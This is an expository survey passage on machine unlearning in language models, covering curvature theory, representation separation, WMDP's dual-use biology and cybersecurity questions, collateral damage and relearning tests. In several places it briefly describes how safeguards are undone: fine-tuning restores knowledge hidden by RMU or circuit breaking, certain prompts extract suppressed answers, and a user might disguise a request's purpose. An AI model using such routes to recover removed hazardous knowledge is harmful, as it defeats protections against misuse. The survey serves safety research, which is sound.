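Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyse overlap in curvature instead of gradients. They assume that the model starts at a minimum $w^*$ where the gradient of every individual example is zero. Near such a minimum, each example's gradient is its Hessian $H_i$ multiplied by the displacement of the weights from $w^*$. Taking $w^*$ as the origin, a step that descends the retain loss and ascends the forget loss is

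$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\bar H_r - \alpha\,\bar H_f\right] w_k$$

where $\bar H_r$ and $\bar H_f$ are averages over small batches and $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting. Chang and Khanna count unlearning as successful if the weights move away from $w^*$ without limit, and as unsuccessful if they return.

In a model with two weights, let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and $\eta$ be 0.5. If the losses on both sets have a curvature of 2 along the first weight, the retain term dominates. Each step multiplies any displacement along that weight by $1 - 0.5 \times (1.8 - 0.2) = 0.2$, so the model soon returns to where it started. If the forget loss instead has the same curvature only along the second weight, where the retain loss is flat, the retain term does not oppose the ascent. Each step then multiplies the displacement along the second weight by 1.1, and after 50 steps it is more than a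 hundred times as large.

The full analysis includes the noise from sampling small batches. It forms a weighted average of the two Hessians for every pair of one retain and one forget example. The average of these over all pairs is a matrix $D$, and the coherence $\sigma$ measures how far the pairs' curvatures share the same directions. With $n_r$ retain examples, $n_f$ forget examples and batches of size $B$, the weights diverge if

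$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{\tfrac{n_r}{B}-1} + \alpha\, n_r\sqrt{\tfrac{n_f}{B}-1}\right)}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ is the highest curvature in $D$. Greater coherence raises the threshold, so the model resists forgetting. Chang and Khanna add that high coherence between the two sets makes forgetting updates damage retained performance. This is an interpretation of the theory, since the theorems concern only whether the weights leave the minimum. A model can also leave it by breaking down altogether.

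In simulations with artificial Hessians, the predicted boundary between returning and diverging closely matched the observed one. Chang and Khanna also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The noise forced the network to memorise more details specific to individual images, which should have lowered coherence. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. They recorded only the forget loss, so the test supports the prediction about resistance but provides no evidence about damage.

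The zero-gradient assumption suits small classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, but it is doubtful for language models, which cannot predict every token of a large collection of text. Where the assumption holds, curvature causes the damage, and projecting out average loss gradients does little to prevent it.

### An experiment with graded separation

Most evidence on overlap compares different forget sets or unlearning methods, so other differences could explain the results. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens) so that the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees.

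They sorted the articles into three groups. Biology, about 3.7% of the tokens, was the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment formed an adjacent group of closely related fields. Everything else, including history and the unrelated sciences, was the retain set.

To separate biology they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and co-authors had introduced in 2025 to confine knowledge of a chosen subject to a chosen part of a network. In each of the model's 16 layers, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units form a biology subnetwork. SGTM then treats training texts in three ways:

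- For a biology text, the model makes its predictions as usual, but the gradients of all weights outside the biology subnetwork become zero. Only the subnetwork learns from the text.
- For a random 10% of the other texts, the model sets the biology subnetwork to zero before making its predictions. The remaining weights learn to manage without it.
- For all other texts, training proceeds normally and updates every weight.

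Shilov and co-authors deleted the subnetwork after training to remove the knowledge, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it and used SGTM only to create separation. Their six models were trained ordinarily first, then with SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. Scattering the SGTM steps at random would have given a less useful range of separation, because even a few of them can produce substantial separation.

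To check the separation, they took 1,024 texts from each of two groups, averaged the final-layer hidden states over each text and scaled each average to length one. They then compared the two groups of vectors using three measures. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the groups to the separation between them. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the groups' averages after a nonlinear transformation, and the sliced Wasserstein distance averages the distance between the groups along random directions.

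All three showed biology moving away from the retain set as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Biology separated from the adjacent fields only about two-thirds as much as it did from the retain set. The retain and adjacent groups, which SGTM had treated alike, also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology, some of which moved into the biology subnetwork.

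They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, WGA and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA here combined training on the retain set with gradient ascent weighted towards tokens the model predicted confidently. WDR trained on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds. They stopped each run once the loss on biology text slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, since any further rise would reflect general damage.

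The comparison below was made when loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. It shows how much loss on other text had risen in the most separated models, those with at least 60% SGTM steps, relative to the model with no SGTM steps.

| Method | Retain set | Adjacent fields |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear order |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower | slightly lower |

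The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the six models fell into the same two groups as in the measures of separation. For RMU, the model with 20% SGTM was an exception and did about as well as the most separated models. RMU's damage was very small in every model, about a hundredth of WDR's, so a fourfold reduction matters less in absolute terms. For WDR, the two groups' averages were in the expected order, but their margins of error overlapped.

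Unlearning damaged the adjacent fields more than the retain set. These fields were less separated from biology, and because none of the methods trained on them, they had no retain loss to repair the damage. Separation still brought a large relative benefit with WGA, but within any one model, medicine and chemistry remained more exposed to damage than history or geography.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than overlap. SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which might make it easier to remove even if its activations pointed in the same directions as before. The experiment still rules out differences in data or unlearning method as the explanation, so it is stronger evidence than comparisons between forget sets.

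### Consequences for projection

None of the three methods projects gradients, so the fourfold figure is not direct evidence about OrthoGrad, GU or COP. It does show that the structure a model acquires in training can change the difficulty of unlearning severalfold. A projection can only use the directions available in the finished model, so it cannot create the separation that SGTM produced, which required topic labels and control over pre-training.

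The squared-sine formula suggests that projection would preserve more of each forgetting step, and so work better, in the more separated models if greater separation also means larger angles between the forget and retain gradients, or between the layer inputs that some projections use. Wybitul and colleagues measured distances between final-layer activations, and well-separated clusters of activations can still span the same directions. Without the angles, these distances cannot be converted into the share of a step that remains.

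Overlap would probably also affect projected and unprojected methods differently. An unprojected method that reaches a given level of forgetting loses retained knowledge because of the overlap, as WGA did here. A projected method at the same learning rate mainly produces weaker forgetting, and taking a longer step to compensate damages some retained knowledge through curvature. Zhou and colleagues' cybersecurity results for WGA, with and without GU, fit this pattern, but they did not report the overlap between the forget and retain sets in that model, so the match is only suggestive.

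## Dual-use knowledge in biology and cybersecurity

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack both need to know how viruses infect cells, and a security engineer looks for the same software flaws as an intruder. Some overlap between forget and retain data comes from the choice of examples or from how a network was trained. Wybitul and colleagues reduced this overlap by training models to separate biology from other subjects. But dual use may create overlap that no choice of data or training can remove, because both uses need the same knowledge.

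### Three meanings of hazardous knowledge

"Hazardous knowledge" can mean a specific fact, the general understanding that supports such facts, or the skill of combining harmless parts into something dangerous. A forget set can represent some of these better than others.

A specific fact, such as one step in a procedure, is the easiest kind of knowledge to represent in a forget set, because the set can include it in several wordings. However, a complete list of such facts would be a guide to causing harm. Public forget sets therefore contain related material instead, and unlearning has to generalize from that material to the unlisted facts.

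Textbooks and research papers contain plenty of general understanding, so a forget set can easily include it, but the same texts teach legitimate work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that topics such as synthetic biology have no clear boundary and that information about them is scattered across texts on other subjects. It accepts that removing some data could be reasonable, such as the molecular structure of one especially dangerous virus. But a full school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all of school chemistry would go too far.

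There may be no usable forget set for the skill of combining harmless parts into something dangerous. Each part belongs in the retain set, and the dangerous combination may not appear in any training text. Worked examples could represent the skill, but they would be dangerous to write, and their reasoning would be much the same as that used in ordinary science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that a model that has forgotten a dangerous chemical procedure might reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it retains, or find a different route to a harmful substance. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that the model can then reason about it as if nothing had been unlearned.

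### When projection has nothing to separate

The chain rule shows what dual use can do to a projected step. Suppose a model's answers to a legitimate question and a harmful one both depend on the weights only through one piece of shared understanding, $s(\theta)$. The retain loss is then some function $a(s)$ and the forget loss some function $b(s)$, so their gradients are

$$g_r = a'(s)\,\nabla s, \qquad g_f = b'(s)\,\nabla s$$

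The two gradients lie along the same line, so unless the retain gradient is zero, projecting it out of the forget gradient leaves zero, and the model forgets nothing. Dropping the legitimate question from the retain set would allow forgetting, but the model would then lose the shared understanding it needs to answer that question.

The central argument against relying on projection for dual-use knowledge is that projection separates directions in a network, whereas dual use depends on how people apply knowledge. If one representation serves both harmful and legitimate uses, projection may be unable to separate them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs the model only to explain its finer points. Whether that explanation is dangerous depends on what the user already has.

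The main objection is that much dangerous detail is specific, and legitimate work rarely needs it. If the harmful answer also depends on a specific fact, $t(\theta)$, then

$$g_f = \frac{\partial b}{\partial s}\,\nabla s + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t}\,\nabla t$$

Projection removes the first term but keeps whatever part of $\nabla t$ is orthogonal to $\nabla s$. In the earlier three-weight model, where $g_f = (3, 4, 0)$ and $g_r = (1, 0, 0)$, the first weight could hold the shared understanding and the second the specific fact. The projected step, $(0, 4, 0)$, would then remove the fact without changing the understanding. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model could lose its knowledge of historical biological weapons programmes without much effect on its knowledge of general biology or on work on countermeasures.

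The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the danger lies in the details. Removing details could hinder a novice who depends on the model for them, but it would do little to stop someone who can work them out. Removal will probably also protect less as models improve, because a model that reasons better can infer more of the missing details from the general knowledge it keeps.

A network might also represent the purpose of a request, so that offensive and defensive questions about the same fact produce different activations. An unlearning method could use that difference to suppress the fact only in response to offensive questions. But the fact would still be in the weights, and a user might get around the suppression by disguising the purpose of a question.

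### Cybersecurity as the hard case

Defenders and attackers share an unusually large amount of knowledge in cybersecurity. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can patch it, and this involves the same careful reading of code that attackers do. Removing a model's ability to recognise flaws would make it less useful to both.

Li and colleagues say that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence. For example, they note that knowing how to detect unusual network activity could help a power grid operator notice an intrusion or help an intruder imitate normal traffic. They conclude that WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions are both useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but that the biology questions may be a better guide to what a model should unlearn.

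Knowing how to exploit a flaw is more specific to attack than knowing how to find one. But companies hire security professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and these professionals use many of the same tools as criminals.

### How WMDP chose its questions and texts

Li and colleagues started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to complete. They then divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is basic knowledge that every model should keep, such as what ransomware is, and the highest is material too dangerous to publish. WMDP tests the middle level, on the assumption that removing this knowledge would also remove much of the most dangerous material. Within that level, the researchers favoured knowledge useful mainly for attack, because unlearning defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users.

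Li and colleagues had to judge which dual-use knowledge to treat as hazardous. Of the 1,273 biology questions, 228 concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but believed that giving the general public access to the information would add little value and could cause harm. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them. Many of these require interpreting source code, machine code or network traffic, which defenders also have to do. For chemistry, Li and colleagues published questions but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

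They also collected forget texts and subject-specific retain texts for the two subjects they did try to unlearn.

| Subject | Forget texts | Subject-specific retain texts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Research papers, including those used to write the questions | Papers on general biology, excluding the forget papers and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics |
| Cybersecurity | GitHub passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive content | GitHub passages on topics such as databases, operating systems and web development |

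Their own method, RMU, did not use these retain texts. It worked better with retain text clearly different from the forget set, because training on similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used Wikipedia text, and they acknowledge that this did not specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep.

A projection method requires the same choice of retain text. Wikipedia text would leave ordinary virology largely unprotected. General biology papers would protect more of it, but the projection would then probably remove more of the forgetting step. The keyword filter also excludes legitimate papers that mention the hazardous topics, and unlearning is most likely to damage the work they describe.

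The WMDP questions mainly measure factual knowledge and understanding, but they can't always distinguish the two, because a model that has memorised a key fact may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the subject. Li and colleagues suspect that memorised facts are over-represented in the biology questions, many of which come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* adds that the format does not test open-ended reasoning about information supplied by the user. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to combine harmless parts.

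### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU lowered Zephyr's average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only one point. Li and colleagues also reported scores for the individual MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous topics, and for two larger models, Yi and Mixtral. The table gives percent accuracy before and after RMU. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr | Yi | Mixtral |
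|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

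Zephyr's virology score fell 97% of the way to chance, further than its score on the hazardous biology questions, which fell 84% of the way. Yi's virology score dropped slightly below chance. Computer security scores fell less, but Zephyr's still fell half of the way to chance and Yi's nearly two-thirds. Scores in college biology and college computer science stayed mostly intact. Individual MMLU subjects have few questions, so a change of a few points means little, but the losses in virology and computer security are far too large to dismiss as noise.

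These losses barely change the average because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology would lower the average by less than half a point, and its 20-point fall in computer security by about a third of a point. A model could lose an entire specialist subject with little change in its average. Small MMLU differences between unlearning methods, such as the half-point gap between UAM and ROSU, are also hard to interpret because they could reflect the loss of one neighbouring subject or slight losses across many.

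Unlearning was also imprecise when the forget topic was harmless. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three ordinary subjects from Zephyr, with textbooks as the forget texts, and tested the model on a related subject each time.

| Subject to forget | Its score | Related subject | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
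| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

Accuracy above chance fell by about three-quarters in jurisprudence (the theory of law) and by about a fifth in econometrics (the statistical branch of economics). Removing knowledge of one subject can therefore damage neighbouring subjects even when no dual-use knowledge is involved, and the damage varies widely between pairs of subjects.

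Unlearning has to reach somewhat beyond the forget set, which can't list every dangerous fact. RMU also lowered scores on Li and colleagues' private set of more sensitive biology questions, so forgetting had spread beyond the public texts, as intended. But it had also spread to introductory virology, and the lower scores on the private questions could mean either that the model lost particular dangerous facts or that it lost most of what it knew about viruses.

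RMU uses no projection, so these results show the kind of damage a projection would need to prevent, but not how well it would prevent it.

### Questions that mix forget and retain content

Benchmarks usually separate forget questions from retain questions, but real questions don't always fit into one group. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), addresses this problem. Their example is a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is made from a toxin that could also serve as a weapon, so the question doesn't clearly belong to either group, and it is unclear how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer.

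BLUR's main test, which is simpler than this example, joins a forget question and an unrelated retain question into one prompt. For WMDP, Hu, Kale and colleagues turned biology and chemistry questions into open-ended ones and paired them with questions from seven college subjects, including astronomy and sociology. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. A score of 1 means that the whole original answer reappeared in order.

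| Method | Retain question alone | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The scores fell by a factor of three or four. In one example, a model asked only about a theorem in number theory still gave a recognisable statement of it, though with nonsense symbols scattered through the answer. When a question about a virus came first in the same prompt, the answer contained nothing about the theorem.

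The size of the effect is uncertain. Hu, Kale and colleagues report no score for the original model on combined prompts, where it might also have worded its answers differently. It did so in the same example, stating the theorem differently when the prompt contained both questions. Gradient ascent and NPO had also damaged the models so badly that even their answers to retain questions alone were far from fluent. The clearest evidence comes from SCRUB, an older method that left answers to single retain questions fairly fluent, and its score fell by the same factor.

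Another test in BLUR uses ordinary MMLU questions but replaces one wrong answer with a term from the forget texts. A question about algebra might have the name of a viral protein among its options. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy was 61.0% on the original questions and 49.7% on the altered ones. After gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, accuracy changed by less than one point. The RMU model evidently retained the material, since it could answer the original questions, but the presence of a forget-set term disrupted its answers.

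The disruption can also carry over from one question to the next. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) applied RMU to Llama 3 and Zephyr and found that mentioning a forget topic early in a conversation could substantially impair later answers. A doctor or biologist who mentions such a topic for a legitimate reason might therefore get worse help for the rest of the conversation, and a benchmark in which each question is tested separately would miss this.

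### Whether the forget texts teach the answers

An unlearning test would be easier to interpret if the forget texts contained the knowledge that the questions measure. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether WMDP's texts do in *SHRED*, which presents their unlearning method of the same name. The method uses no retain set and lowers the probability of the least predictable words in each forget text. It can't target an idea that never appears in those texts, so its results depend heavily on how well the texts cover the questions.

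They searched the forget texts for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding very common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The high figure for biology is unsurprising because the biology forget set includes papers used to write the questions.

Because a question and a forget text can share a word without covering the same knowledge, Hu, Rostami and colleagues also examined the first five matching cybersecurity questions. Only one match was genuine: the forget text covered a command very similar to the one in the answer. The rest were coincidences. For example, one answer mentioned an address in a computer's memory, while the forget text mentioned the address of a network card. Another question asked for the output of a short program, which requires working through the calculation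 step by step, a skill that can't be learned from any single text.

From this sample, Hu, Rostami and colleagues estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. That estimate is very uncertain, because the sample was not random and one genuine match in five is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. The method can also miss texts that teach an idea in different words. The researchers report no similar inspection for biology, so some of the 92.9% may be coincidental too.

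SHRED lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score by about three to five points, whereas RMU lowered it by almost sixteen. Hu, Rostami and colleagues think the difference arises because RMU broadly disrupts reasoning about the subject, wherever the knowledge came from. If they are right, a large drop may come mainly from damage to a skill that defenders also need. The fall in MMLU computer security scores fits this explanation. The researchers still regard WMDP as a useful measure of hazardous ability, but not of whether a model has forgotten particular texts.

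The mismatch also matters for projection. A projection method computes its forgetting step from the forget texts, so the step can affect the knowledge needed for an unrelated question only through directions that the texts and the question share. Removing the broad directions from the step would protect general ability, but it could also prevent the step from affecting that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding their projection to the WGA objective restored most of the model's general knowledge and much of its cybersecurity score. But the projection also weakened the forgetting step overall, so the results don't show which effect caused the cybersecurity score to recover.

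### Where to draw the line

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning can help remove abilities useful for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It adds that current methods often fail to remove them robustly and may harm knowledge that developers want to keep. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* quotes the first claim and replies that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, but can't control what people do with the model's other outputs. It recommends treating unlearning as one tool among several and testing it separately for each purpose.

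Barez and colleagues distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. They expect much less from unlearning in biology and cybersecurity, where a model may rebuild what was removed and the effects on other knowledge are hard to predict. Removing a specific fact resembles removing data, and removing the skill of combining harmless parts resembles controlling a capability, but general understanding falls between the two. The virology results suggest that unlearning can strongly affect understanding, and that the difficulty is doing so without harming legitimate users.

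Developers who filter dual-use text out of the training data also have to choose a boundary. Li and colleagues suggest drawing it between users as well as between topics. The public would use the unlearned model, while approved people, such as virologists and security professionals, could use the original under strict conditions. Removing too much would then do less harm, because the people who most need the lost knowledge could still access it. However, the developer would have to verify its users' identities and intentions. It would also have to keep control of the original model, which it cannot do once anyone can download the weights.

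## Removal, suppression and relearning

Unlearning can lower a test score by removing knowledge or by suppressing it. Removed knowledge is no longer in the weights to recover. Suppressed knowledge is still there, but the model no longer shows it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction precise. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, had the true date been 1949. More formally, let $Y$ be the answer and $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$. An unlearning method $U$ fully removes the fact if and only if

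$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from the model's other knowledge.

A benchmark score measures outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Deeb and Roger note that after RMU, simple classifiers fail to extract the answers from the model's hidden states, but certain prompts can still get the model to produce the answers.

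*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a perfect match in behaviour does not imply removal. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Because the models' outputs had been nearly identical before the Korean training, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its weights. An arithmetic experiment, in which the knowledge to forget was multiplication and division, gave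 the same result.

### Who can retrain the model

Suppression may be enough when a developer keeps the weights private and controls what users can do. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard to reach, but add that resistance to clever prompts is difficult to measure and easy to overestimate.

The distinction between removal and suppression matters most when other people can change the weights. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such situations, one in which the developer has published the weights and one in which the weights are private but customers can fine-tune the model through a paid service. The service's provider can at least inspect the training data customers submit, but a developer cannot monitor or recall published weights.

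Fine-tuning can restore hazardous knowledge unintentionally. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that, much like RMU, redirects the hidden states for harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective, and the model's scores on hazardous biology rose again. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could undo the safeguard without noticing.

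### The held-out relearning test

If an unlearned model's score recovers after training on the forget set, the model may still have had the knowledge in suppressed form, or the training may have taught it the answers from scratch. The number of training steps the recovery takes is little help in telling these apart without a comparison.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by using independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on some and test it on the rest. The retraining data do not contain or imply the answers to the test questions, so if the model can answer them again, the answers must have remained in its weights. Retraining can expose them because an unlearning method usually hides all the facts in a similar way, and undoing this for some facts tends to undo it for the rest.

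Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B with four collections of facts. For each collection, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. Three collections contained knowledge from pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated groups of MMLU subjects, and a reduced version of WMDP. To make the WMDP questions independent, they discarded near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The fourth collection contained birth years for invented people, which the model first learned through fine-tuning.

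They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. In the main comparison, accuracy on retained questions could fall by no more than 5%. They report a recovery rate, defined as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing contributes to both the original and recovered accuracies. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's accuracy above chance, which would still be most of the knowledge. The result dates from 2024 and covers only those methods.

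On the collection of events, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, which is chance level, but retraining still restored much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The need to protect the retain set therefore does not explain why that knowledge stayed in the weights, and severe damage to a model is not evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

The invented birth years were an exception. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so held-out accuracy must have been too. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so little recoverable knowledge seems to have remained. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, in which a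 model also learns about invented authors through fine-tuning, can make forgetting look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pre-training. However, this evidence comes from one dataset, and the result was sensitive to its details. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version that accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday.

### What the test can miss

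Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of these birth years quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

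A failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used for skills. Writing code and finding flaws in it, for example, can't be divided into parts where practising one doesn't help with another. The test therefore can't be applied to much of the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP.

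Lee and colleagues' comparison also works for skills. Practising multiplication teaches a model to multiply, but if unlearning removed the skill, the unlearned model should learn no faster than a model that never learned to multiply. The comparison requires training that second model, which is affordable at 100 million parameters but very expensive at the size of a commercial system.

Models can also improve on multiple-choice tests by exploiting patterns in the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Training on deliberately false biology texts also often raised the scores of models that had not been trained on the real ones, and the researchers suspect that the false texts helped the models exploit such patterns. A rising score after retraining is therefore convincing only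 if a model without the knowledge improves less. For their own tests, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model is never shown the options together.

### Recovery from loosely related text

Unlearned models can relearn without training on any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on general public information related to WMDP topics, after checking that it contained no direct answers to the test questions. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model scored the replies. The original Zephyr model's average score was 5.92.

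| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The scores measure how relevant and helpful a reply seems, so they may overstate how much accurate knowledge returned. In the published example, the unlearned model's reply was mostly broken text, so some of the improvement could come from the model writing fluently again. Because the questions do not cover independent facts, the related text may also have helped the model work out some answers.

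Hu, Fu and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on passages after removing every sentence that named Hermione Granger. The model began to supply her name again. In a similar test on TOFU, a model recovered the titles of invented books that did not appear in the new training text. Both attempts succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been more extensive. The model had learned the invented titles through fine-tuning, so knowledge learned that way can also come back.

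Image classifiers can recover accuracy on forgotten images after fine-tuning on the retained data alone. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget individual training images, which reduced accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which included none of the forgotten images, restored it to nearly 100%. Many unlearning methods train on the retain set to repair damage, and this result suggests that continuing such training could reverse the forgetting.

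### Why protecting the retain set is not enough

Neither Deeb and Roger nor Hu, Fu and colleagues tested methods that use retain-orthogonal updates, and there is little evidence about relearning for methods that do. Shamsian and colleagues evaluated OrthoGrad on images and speech, using accuracy, word error rates and membership inference, a test of whether particular examples can be identified as training data. They ran no relearning test, and Belieni and colleagues ran none for COP. Zhou and colleagues' main results for GU cover forgetting, retention, general usefulness and privacy, without further training. Sondej and Yang did run relearning tests on CIR, which targets what is specific to the forget set.

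The theory behind retain-orthogonal updates gives no reason to expect durable forgetting. It limits how much a forgetting step affects retained knowledge, but not how much later training can reverse the forgetting. In the earlier three-weight model, projection reduced the forget gradient from $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(0, 4, 0)$, so each unlearning step raised the forget loss by $16\eta$. Someone who later trains on similar text has no reason to project, so each of their steps follows the whole gradient and lowers the loss by $25\eta$. If the gradients stayed constant, 16 such steps would undo 25 steps of unlearning.

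Methods that project layer inputs leave some knowledge completely untouched. Let $V$ contain an orthonormal basis of the protected input directions. The total change $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights then satisfies $\Delta W V = 0$, and so

$$(W + \Delta W)\,VV^{\top} = W\,VV^{\top}$$

A projected update leaves the part of the layer that acts on protected inputs unchanged. If some hazardous knowledge depends on that part, the update can only suppress it, by changing how the layer responds to other inputs so that the model does not use the knowledge. A model can get a perfect retain score even if the knowledge is only suppressed. If the knowledge depends on separate directions, a projected update could remove it, but the orthogonality condition does not guarantee this.

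### Models that never saw the texts

The best baseline for durable removal is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without texts on dual-use biology. They flagged every document containing at least two keywords from a list they built from WMDP's forget texts. Their strong filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of those used in the main stage of pre-training. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in a short final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. They estimate that running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

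The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's biology texts, more than ten times what circuit breaking and similar safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and they also tested high-school and college biology. They left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Li and colleagues found that RMU damaged virology more than any other subject, so the results without it don't show how much legitimate knowledge the model lost through filtering.

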